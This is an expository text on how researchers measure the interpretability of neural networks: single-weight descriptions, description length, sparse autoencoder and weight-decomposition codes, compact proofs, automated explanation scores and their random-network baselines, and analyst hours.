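Counting edges treats every edge as equally easy to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, checked whether single weights have short descriptions. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and showed these to a language model, which wrote 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions. For example, one returns true if the current token is "import" or "from".

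A good description f should be true where the weight matters and false where it doesn't. To test this, the researchers ablated the weight everywhere except where f is true, and called the share of the damage that this undid the recovery. They then did the opposite, keeping the weight only where f is false, and called the share undone the inverse. The score is

score(f) = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

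Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. Keeping the weight only where f is true reduces that increase to 0.0002, a recovery of 0.8. Keeping it only where f is false reduces the increase to 0.0009, an inverse of 0.1. The score is 0.8, which passes the researchers' threshold of 0.75. They reject any f that is true at more than half of all positions, because a function that is always true would score a perfect 1. Under this rule, a function that is true at random positions scores at most 0.5, which is the measure's null baseline.

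The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight counts only if its average score on ten more pieces of text was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, children's-style stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, same stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
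| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and a training set. The sparse model has less than twice as many interpretable weights as the dense one in the first column, but over six times as many in the last. Most of the descriptions of dense weights reflected accidental features of the text they came from.

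Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed. Many of these hardly affect the output, and about a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models passed. So a circuit with nine edges may well contain some that nobody can describe briefly. The length of a description also depends on whether it covers a whole neuron or each of its weights. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, some for one-digit numbers and others for two or three digits. The label "detects numbers" is shorter than the nine descriptions but omits most of their content. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that their functions predict when a weight matters but do not explain what it does then.

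### Bits for the explanation and bits for its mistakes

Edge counts give no way to weigh a circuit's size against its errors. Information theory offers a common unit for the two. Imagine sending someone a complete record of what a model does on a set of inputs. The sender can transmit an explanation E, followed by corrections for the inputs that E gets wrong. This is a two-part code, and its length in bits is

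L(E) + L(behaviour | E).

The minimum description length principle recommends the explanation for which the total is smallest.

A longer explanation shortens the total description only if it covers enough behaviour. Suppose a model closes 1,000 strings with a single or double quotation mark. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. A rough rule that takes 200 bits to state and fails on 50 strings needs another 282 bits to identify those 50, for a total of 482. A more accurate rule that takes 300 bits and fails on 10 strings needs 78 bits of corrections, for a total of 378. If there are only 100 strings and the rules fail at the same rates, the totals are 226 and 307, while listing the answers takes only 100 bits. The totals for the rules leave out the few bits needed to state the number of failures.

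A two-part code removes the need to choose the accuracy α in advance, because an explanation can have any accuracy as long as its length includes the corrections for its errors. But an auditor would be right to object that the code treats all errors alike. The ten failures of the better rule would add only 78 bits even if they were the ten cases in which a model did something dangerous.

The length of E has to include the circuit's location. There are N!/(k!(N − k)!) ways to choose k connections out of N, and the base-2 logarithm of this number gives the bits needed to identify one choice. Identifying 9 connections takes about 161 bits among a million and about 251 among a billion, because each connection's address is about 10 bits longer. By the same reasoning, Gao and colleagues note that the bits needed to specify which weights are nonzero grow roughly as the number of nonzero weights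 times the logarithm of the model's total size.

The same circuit therefore takes over 50% more bits to describe in the larger model. The increase reflects a real difficulty for someone searching for the circuit, who has more places to look, but it makes no difference to someone reading the finished diagram. The description's length also depends on what the recipient already knows. If only a million of the billion weights are nonzero and the recipient has a list of them, the length goes back down to 161 bits. When researchers report that circuits in a larger model have longer descriptions, it is worth checking how much of the difference comes from addresses.

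### Codes made of features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be treated as codes as well. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine transmitting a network's activations to a friend. The sender first transmits the SAE's decoder, which turns features back into activations. For each input, the sender then transmits only the list of active features and their strengths. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the cost per input is at most about

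L₀ (B + log₂ D).

The log₂ D bits identify a feature, as an address identifies a connection in a circuit. For an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each strength, the description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376. Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that the comparison is a little unfair, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations. Their method sets a tolerance for the error and looks for the shortest code within it, without adding bits for the missing part. The tolerance therefore has to be chosen, just as α does.

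The sender transmits the decoder only once. At 7 bits per number, its 25,000 × 768 entries take about 134 million bits. The code saves almost 4,000 bits per token, so the total saving exceeds the size of the decoder after about 34,000 tokens, which is very little text by the standards of language models. For a network that people use on only a few thousand inputs, the same dictionary would be a poor explanation.

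Researchers usually train SAEs to activate as few features as possible, on the assumption that sparse codes are readable. Minimizing description length can lead to a different choice of features. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. The SAE can represent them as two features or split them into three: "A only", "B only" and "both". Splitting is sparser, with an average of 0.19 active features per input instead of 0.20. But it takes about 0.95 bits per input to transmit which of the three are present, compared with 0.94 for the original two, so the description is shorter without the split. If A and B occurred together more often, say in 8% of inputs, the three-way split would need only 0.69 bits and would give the shorter description.

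Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths, all with the same reconstruction error, and compared the lengths of their codes. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns. Very wide SAEs with few active features learned almost whole digits from the training set, which amounts to memorising examples. The SAE with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its features were strokes that recur in several digits. A person describing handwriting would probably also choose strokes, so the shortest code was readable in this case. However, the test used only one small dataset, and the researchers judged readability by looking at the features.

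### Codes made of weights

An SAE describes a network's activations but not how the network computes them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applies description length to the weights instead. Its motivating example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but together they form one mechanism, which the network shouldn't need for inputs unrelated to the sky.

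Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits a network's weights θ into components P₁, …, P_C that add up to θ. It tries to use as few components as possible on any one input, and to keep each component simple. Simplicity here means low rank. A weight matrix of rank 1 responds to a single direction in its input and writes a single direction to its output, and a matrix of rank 2 does the work of two such matrices. The idealised description length for one input is

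Σ (α r_c + log₂ C),

where the sum covers the components active on that input, r_c is the total rank of component c over all layers, and α is now the number of bits of precision for each number (not the accuracy threshold).

With 1,024 components, naming one takes 10 bits. If α is 8, describing two rank-1 components that are active together takes 2 × (8 + 10) = 36 bits, while describing them as one merged rank-2 component takes 16 + 10 = 26. If only one of them is active, the separate description takes 18 bits, but the merged one still takes 26. Merging therefore shortens the average description if both are active in more than 8/18, or 44%, of the cases where at least one is. At α = 30, the break-even point rises to 75%. At α = 0, merging everything is always best, which leaves the original network as a single component. Braun and colleagues accordingly describe α as a setting for the resolution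 of the decomposition. Because a network's description length depends on α, researchers comparing two networks would have to justify using the same α for both.

Adding up to θ is a weak requirement on its own. One could take specialist networks unrelated to the original and add a final component equal to θ minus their sum. The components would add up to θ, and a single specialist would be enough for any input, but they would not describe the original network's mechanisms. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues require that removing any combination of inactive components, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Checking every combination is infeasible, so APD estimates each component's importance from gradients. It also replaces the bit count with quantities that are easier to minimise, so the result is not literally the shortest code.

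APD recovered the known mechanisms, up to a small error, in three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. On a fourth, hand-written network, it was very sensitive to APD's settings, and the published result was chosen from many runs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim list two later methods that also break weights into learned components, stochastic parameter decomposition and local loss landscape decomposition. They chose to study raw weights partly because a learned component may reflect the decomposition's training objective rather than the network's computation. Studying raw weights works only for sparse models, since almost no raw weight in their dense models had a reliable description.

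### The length of a proof

Unlike descriptions of circuits, features and components, a proof doesn't need a separate test of whether it is right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured understanding by how little computation it takes to prove that a model works.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time. The trivial way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million. This yields the exact accuracy and requires no insight into the model, but the proof is long. The researchers measure a proof's length in arithmetic operations, and this one takes about 2⁴⁷.

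The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. A proof that uses this mechanism needs to check only certain sequences with at most three different numbers, because any of these models that gets those right is guaranteed to get the rest right. Shorter proofs also replace parts of the model with approximations. A proof has to assume the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained, so Gross and colleagues describe it as a "pessimal" ablation. Faithfulness scores are hard to compare because they depend on whether the ablation uses zeros, averages or other inputs. Assuming the worst case avoids that choice, but it is far more severe than any of those options.

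| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Same, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. The refinement in the third proof relies on some quantities in the model barely varying with one of their inputs. It doubles the guaranteed accuracy at about the same length, so understanding a model better can improve the guarantee as much as lengthening the proof.

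The last column shows the unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the assumptions about its structure are correct. Someone who treats the model as a black box needs 2³⁰ parameters, one for each of the 64 output scores on each of the 64⁴ inputs. An analyst who knows the structure needs far fewer. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, though the researchers call the correlation only suggestive.

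They also found that at a given length, the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. For example, the account of the attention head treats one matrix as having rank 1. This is nearly true in every model, and the guarantee was tighter in the models where it was closer to true. This is encouraging for comparing models, because the same proof strategy revealed differences in how well an explanation fits networks with the same architecture and task.

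It is doubtful that this approach can work for larger networks. The matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of those separately, every error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They could rule out the worst case only by multiplying out the matrices, which is the work they wanted to avoid. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors cancel. If so, a deep network could have a clear mechanism but no short proof, and proof length would exaggerate how hard the network is to interpret. They suggest settling for guarantees that hold in the typical case instead of the worst case.

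### A language and its reader

The length of a description depends on the language it is in. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give an example from the circuit that closes strings, where one weight keeps the model from predicting a closing mark too early. When their functions could use only the current token, the best description of this weight scored −0.98. Letting the functions also use the previous eight tokens raised the best score to +0.83, which made the weight interpretable without changing the model.

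A classical theorem limits how much the length of a description can depend on the language. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for the same object differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the languages. This constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can easily be thousands of bits, and the address of the nine-edge circuit takes only 161. The theorem also doesn't cover restricted languages, such as tests on single tokens, in which some objects have no description of any length.

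Some material adds length to a description in one language but not in another. The sparse Python models include a full table of how often each token follows each other token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store it. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, that is over four million numbers. The search for circuits never touches the table, so the table adds nothing to their size. The researchers reason that such a table is easy to understand however big it is. That is sensible, but it means they judged the table's readability before measuring the size of any circuit.

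One reply is to choose the language deliberately, so that it stands for a human reader. In an efficient code, an explanation that the reader considers likely in advance gets a short code word:

L(E) = −log₂ P(E).

The probability distribution P is called a prior. If a programmer would expect a signal for "inside an open string" with probability 1/1,000, describing it takes her about 10 bits, while someone who had to define strings first would need far more. A language model could supply rough values of P, since it assigns a probability to any sentence of an explanation. A vague explanation would take few bits to state, but the many corrections it needs would offset this by lengthening the second part of the code. The drawback is that the measure now depends on the reader, although complexity was supposed to be the one sense of difficulty that didn't depend on the analyst. For example, a chess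 network's mechanisms have shorter descriptions under a chess player's prior than under a biologist's.

Even with a good prior, a short description may be impossible to follow. A compressed computer file is short because its maker removed every regularity that could help a reader. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a compositional requirement, which they call independent additivity. An explanation of several features together should be the sum of the explanations of each:

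e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Without this, a reader of a dictionary of 25,000 features might have to consider more than 300 million pairs, as well as larger groups. An SAE with a linear decoder meets the requirement for the activations, because it adds up one vector per feature. But the later layers are not linear, so the effects of two features on the output may not be additive, and a description of the whole mechanism can need to include interactions between features even if a description of one layer does not.

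In the sparse Python models, a small circuit can still be hard to read. The simplified circuit for nested lists has 4 edges, fewer than the 9 in the circuit for closing strings. But the channels it uses have 283 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the string circuit, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. They also tested whether features could be reduced to an on-off signal, which would make them simpler to explain. Allowing more nonzero weights generally made this easier but also made the circuits larger. Ranking the models by circuit size would therefore favor sparser ones, while ranking them by on-off features would generally favor denser ones. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

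Finally, nobody can compute the shortest description. For general-purpose languages, mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every object. For circuits, the search is finite but too large to complete, since the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small have 2³²⁴⁹¹ subsets. Researchers can therefore only report the shortest description they have found, which depends heavily on how they search. Gao and colleagues' learned switches found much smaller circuits than an older gradient-based method at every target loss, so the same models would have looked harder to interpret with the older method. Even the learned switches left some useless nodes, which the researchers had to remove by hand.

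Even if analysts retune the search for every model and task, as Gao and colleagues did, it can suit one kind of network better than another, and retuning can't guarantee that it finds the shortest description. A 161-bit description proves that a mechanism needs at most 161 bits, but if the shortest description found for another model's mechanism is 2,000 bits, a shorter one may still exist. To show that the first model is simpler, analysts would need a lower limit for the second, and no such limit is available for trained networks of any size. Description length can therefore establish that a model is easy to interpret, but the claim that a model is hard to interpret always rests partly on failing to find a shorter description.

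## What do automated explanation scores measure?

A language model wrote the short Python functions that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested as descriptions of single weights. Automated explanation scores apply the same idea to features, usually with descriptions in ordinary English. An SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to interpret one by one, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The usual procedure has three steps:

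1. Run the network on a large body of text and collect passages in which the feature is active.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short explanation such as "legal terminology".
3. Give only the explanation to a second model, the scorer, which predicts where the feature is active in passages that the explainer has not seen. The score is the agreement between these predictions and the real activations.

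A feature gets a low score if no sentence can describe its activity, if the explainer describes it badly, or if the scorer misreads the description. A low score, like a long description length, therefore doesn't prove that a feature is hard to explain.

### Correlation and accuracy

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the much older GPT-2. The scorer simulated the neuron by predicting a number for every token, and the score was the correlation between these numbers and the real activations:

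r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²),

where aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A perfect simulation scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron score 0 on average.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced five methods that take less. Two of them, detection and fuzzing, recur in later work. In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. *Group-SAE* (2024), a study of ways to train SAEs with less compute, describes fuzzing as the closer of the two to simulation, because both fuzzing and simulation work at the level of tokens.

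*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, uses detection. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write its score as

score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

where M is the number of test passages, yₘ is 1 if the feature is active in passage m and 0 if not, and ŷₘ is the scorer's answer. The bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the score is plain accuracy.

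The chance level of this score depends on the mix of passages. If a share π of them is active and the scorer answers "active" at random with probability q, its expected accuracy is

πq + (1 − π)(1 − q).

If half the passages are active, a scorer that ignores the explanation has an expected accuracy of 0.5, however often it answers "active". But if only 1% are active, it can reach 0.99 by always answering "inactive".

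Some researchers report the AUROC, because its chance level is 0.5 for any mix of active and inactive examples. The AUROC is the probability that the scorer rates a random active example above a random inactive one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is the worst one would expect from detection or the AUROC, but a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the explanation has some predictive value.

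### One feature with several scores

In an invented example, a feature is active on words for bad weather, strongly on "rain" and more weakly on "wind" and "snow". The explainer receives only the feature's strongest examples and outputs the explanation "words for rain". One test sentence is "Heavy rain and strong wind closed the road all night". The real activations are 2 on "Heavy", 8 on "rain", 4 on "wind" and 0 on the other seven words. From this explanation, the scorer predicts 10 on "rain" and 0 on every other word.

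The explanation missed two of the three active words, but the correlation is still 0.87 because the largest activation dominates the calculation. The correlation also ignores scale, so predicting 1 on "rain" instead of 10 would have given the same score.

For detection, the result depends on which passages researchers choose. The table shows three versions of a test with 100 passages, all using the same feature and explanation.

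| Active passages | Inactive passages | Right on active | Right on inactive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak activity | Random | 32 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 0.80 |
| Strong activity only | Random | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 0.97 |
| Strong and weak activity | "Rain" in another sense, as in "Purple Rain" | 32 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.57 |

The explanations "words for rain", "weather" and "the outdoors" would all do well against random passages, because most of those have nothing to do with weather. Near misses are needed to tell these explanations apart. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for a feature's description. It counts selected active examples alone as weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen active and inactive passages as moderate evidence, and tests with near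 misses and counterexamples as stronger evidence. The survey also mentions a test of whether one explanation fits several unrelated features, which a vague explanation easily could.

Weak activity causes errors in practice too. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of about 0.75 for both detection and fuzzing. The scorer was right 85% of the time on average when it labeled an example active, but it found only 64% of the active examples. The explanations mostly described the strongest examples, but the test also included weaker ones.

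### Transformers with random weights

Even a carefully balanced test leaves open whether the feature reflects anything that the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this with a null baseline. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models in which there should be little to find:

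- In one version, random noise replaced every weight. The noise had the same mean and variance as the trained weights it replaced.
- Another version was the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the model's input and output.
- A third was the model at the start of its training, before it had learned anything.
- As a control, the researchers took the trained model and fed it fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token looked the same twice.

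The study sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, wrote the explanations and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the AUROC curves of the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control was near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, so the trained version stood out more.

Random networks can score well because they still treat the same token similarly each time, so an SAE can find a direction for a single word. Features from the random versions responded to "papers", "trainers" or "tasks", and this activity is easy to predict. There is also a mathematical reason to expect some structure. If the input to a layer is a sparse mixture of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse list z. Heap and colleagues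 found in toy experiments that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains the scores. They also point out that passing on the structure of the input is a basic form of computation, which the SAE may be describing correctly.

To separate single-word features from more abstract ones, they measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

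H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A feature that is active only at "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active at eight different words has 3 bits. In trained models, the average entropy rose from early to late layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random versions, it tended to stay low.

Entropy alone does not measure abstractness, since it was consistently high in the control, whose features had no discernible meaning. It is informative when combined with the explanation score. In the random versions of the largest model, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and a high score, which means that they responded to many different words that one explanation covered. These features are much better evidence of learning than a high average score.

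Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture far more in trained models than in random ones without the average scores showing it, so their finding doesn't establish that SAEs can't tell the two apart. Their experiments cover one family of models, one text collection and one explainer. They also mention two earlier studies in which random networks did worse. In one, explanation scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and in the other, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess transformers than in random ones.

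They suggest that the chess result arises because many concepts in language, like the word "serendipitous", are rare in the input itself, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be. A random network would then have less structure in its input to pass on in chess than in text. If so, the null baseline is lower for chess, and the same explanation score would be stronger evidence of learning in a chess network.

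### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. Before that, they tested whether SAEs recover known features. They made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The most common directions occurred up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest. They then trained four SAE designs, each with the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

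All four designs reached an explained variance of about 71%. This is the share of the variation in the activations x that the SAE's reconstruction x̂ captures:

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖².

Yet three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43%. Almost all the directions that the SAEs found were common ones. In this experiment, the most common 8% of directions account for roughly 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without finding the rest.

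This experiment couldn't produce explanation scores, because random directions have no meaning to explain. It is still relevant because an average explanation score covers only the features in the dictionary, so features that the SAE missed can't lower it. How much real SAEs miss is uncertain. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered 3 out of 3,200. The artificial directions also occurred independently of one another, which the features of a real network probably don't. Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be harder.

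For real activations, they used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines, which restrict either the decoder or the encoder, the part that determines how active each feature is:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random throughout training.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but has to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. (This is 1 for identical directions and typically about 0.02 for unrelated ones in this model.)
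- With a frozen encoder, a random direction determines when each feature is active, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, explained 200 features per SAE, using up to 15 of each feature's strongest passages. For each feature, it then judged 50 passages where the feature was active at varying strengths and 50 random passages where it was inactive. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, and the version with the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 (0.88 in the body of the paper). The fully trained SAE also scored close to the soft-frozen version on two other standard tests: 0.72 against 0.69 for picking out a known concept from a single feature, and 0.72 against 0.73 for editing facts.

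Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. For explanation scores, the evidence is somewhat weaker than 0.87 and 0.90 suggest. The score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version's encoder could learn freely. The frozen encoder is the closer null baseline, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The explanation score therefore distinguished learned patterns of activity from random ones, but it did not measure whether the decoder's directions are the ones the network uses. The researchers also measured explanation scores in only one run, so it is unclear whether the gap of 0.03 is more than noise.

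Both groups recommend random baselines as a routine check. Korznikov and colleagues propose training all three frozen versions alongside any new SAE, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. Heap and colleagues recommend using randomised models as baselines and also measuring how abstract the features are.

How impressive a score looks depends heavily on the baseline. One could rescale a score s with a baseline b in the same way as faithfulness, as (s − b)/(1 − b). A score of 0.90 then becomes 0.80 if the baseline is the chance level of 0.5, but 0.23 if the baseline is the soft-frozen version's 0.87.

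### Scores and usefulness

A pragmatic reply is that a feature's origin doesn't matter if people can use the feature. One use is steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations as the model generates text, to move the text towards the corresponding concept. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher explanation scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels.

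Steering with a feature changed the activations from x to x + αmv, where v is the feature's direction, m is a measure of its usual strength and α sets the size of the change. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0.

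The researchers compared the two rankings of SAEs using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They found a τ of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token. It was positive at 320 or fewer active features, though not always distinguishable from zero. At about 520 and 820 it was slightly negative, but this could have been due to chance. The correlation also varied between language models, from 0.22 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.46 in Qwen-2.5-3B.

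Many features hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues then selected those that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Selection at least doubled the average steering score in each of the three language models. An SAE's explanation score had no clear relation to its percentage improvement from selection (τ = −0.07), which Wang and colleagues interpret as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness. But the improvement is relative to the SAE's earlier steering score, so the same increase is a smaller percentage for an SAE that already steered well. The correlation therefore doesn't show that explanation scores are unrelated to how well the selected features steer.

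The weak link is unsurprising, because the explanation score tests what makes a feature active, while steering tests what the feature does to the output. If the weather feature is active at "rain", it might make "umbrella" more likely or have no noticeable effect. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring tests whether an explanation fits the effects of changing a feature, and they found that it accounts for some features that the other methods miss. Anyone who wants to know what a feature does inside the model needs a score of this kind, because the common scores don't measure those effects.

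### What moves the average

To get a model's average explanation score, an explainer describes the features of an SAE, a scorer rates each description, and the ratings are averaged. Changing the SAE, explainer or scorer can change the score even if the model stays the same.

Scores depend partly on the explainer. OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that average scores were higher with more capable explainers and when GPT-4 revised its explanations after seeing counterexamples. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those of humans. Scores from 2023 and 2026 therefore differ partly because explainers have improved, and an explainer that knows more about one subject than another may raise the scores of models of that subject. One machine score for vision models uses images instead of written explanations. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and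 Kumar, 2025) also does without a language model as judge. It scores an SAE on pairs of contrasting stories, and its results have a rank correlation of over 70% with those of *SAEBench*. Not using a judge makes the score cheaper and easier to reproduce, but agreement with *SAEBench* can't show that either measures learned features.

Dictionary width and sparsity can affect the average score by changing what counts as one feature. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one feature for punctuation, and a wider one has separate features for commas and full stops. These more specific features are easier to describe, so the average may rise even though the model hasn't changed. The multilingual study found that more specific features tended to score higher. But the effect may be small. Scores changed little when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary from 16 to 128 times the width of the activations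 in one Pythia model and allowed 16 or 32 active features.

In their more extreme test, on a larger Pythia model, a dictionary only twice as wide as the activations, with four active features, reconstructed the activations far worse than the standard one but got similar explanation scores. An SAE can therefore miss much of what a layer represents without its average explanation score dropping much. Too little training did lower the scores in later layers, so a model whose SAE had less training can look harder to interpret than it is.

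Average scores also depend on which features are sampled. *Group-SAE* used 64 features per SAE, Heap and colleagues used 100, and Korznikov and colleagues used 200. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 100 features has a standard error of 0.15/√100 = 0.015, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.021. A gap of 0.03 between two models could then easily be due to the choice of features. Researchers would need about 450 features from each model to distinguish a gap of 0.02 from zero.

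Random sampling also gives rare features the same weight as common ones. For example, if 90% of a dictionary's features are narrow and score 0.95, while the other 10% are broad, score 0.60 and account for 80% of all activity, the plain average is 0.92 but the average weighted by activity is 0.67. The plain average is a better guide to how readable a randomly chosen feature is, while the weighted average is a better guide to how much of the activity on a typical page of text one could describe.

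Automated explanation scores are most misleading for comparing models of different sizes. In the experiments of Heap and colleagues, AUROC increased with size in both trained and random models. Someone who looked only at the trained models might conclude that larger language models are easier to interpret. Heap and colleagues suspect that AUROC rose because the larger models had wider dictionaries, since they made each dictionary 64 times as wide as the model's activations. But varying the width within a single model made little difference. The gap between trained and random versions, which comes closer to measuring what training contributed, was narrower in the larger models. That doesn't show that larger models are harder to interpret, because a high score for a random network leaves little room for a trained one to do better.

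## How many hours does an analyst need?

Measuring difficulty in analyst hours directly shows an auditor with two weeks to examine a model whether that is enough time. She can't tell from a circuit size of 9 edges or an explanation score of 0.9, because either result may have taken an afternoon or a year to produce.

Hours are also the same unit for every network, whereas it is unclear how an edge in a chess network compares with an edge in a language model. And hours include the time spent finding the right idea, which the length of the final explanation doesn't reflect, as with the transformer that does modular addition.

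The argument against using hours is that they depend on much besides the network. A new software library can halve them, and an analyst may happen to try the right hypothesis first or tenth. An analyst with low standards finishes early, which makes the model look easy to interpret. The other measures also depend on tools and choices, but researchers can rerun a circuit search with new settings, whereas an analyst can't forget an explanation and find it again.

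### What researchers have reported

The published figures are rough. Gao and colleagues spent "roughly a researcher-day" on each circuit they read in full in their weight-sparse models. They read three such circuits, in two models, for tasks chosen because they looked simple. The day included removing useless nodes by hand and checking node descriptions by changing activations.

Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2025 that it took them a few hours to understand the circuits they could see in the attribution graph for one prompt, even when the prompt was only tens of words long. They expected to need better methods, and perhaps help from AI, for the chains of reasoning that modern models write, which run to thousands of words.

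In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, picks the letter A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice test once it has worked out which answer is right. They found 45 parts (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) that together accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the right letter. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output.

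Lieberum and colleagues then tried to work out how these heads recognise the right letter. On ordinary questions, they could compress the signals that a head compares to three dimensions without harming its performance, and these dimensions seemed to represent something like "Nth item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to half of the loss, so the explanation was partial. They describe the manual work as "very labor intensive" but don't say how long it took.

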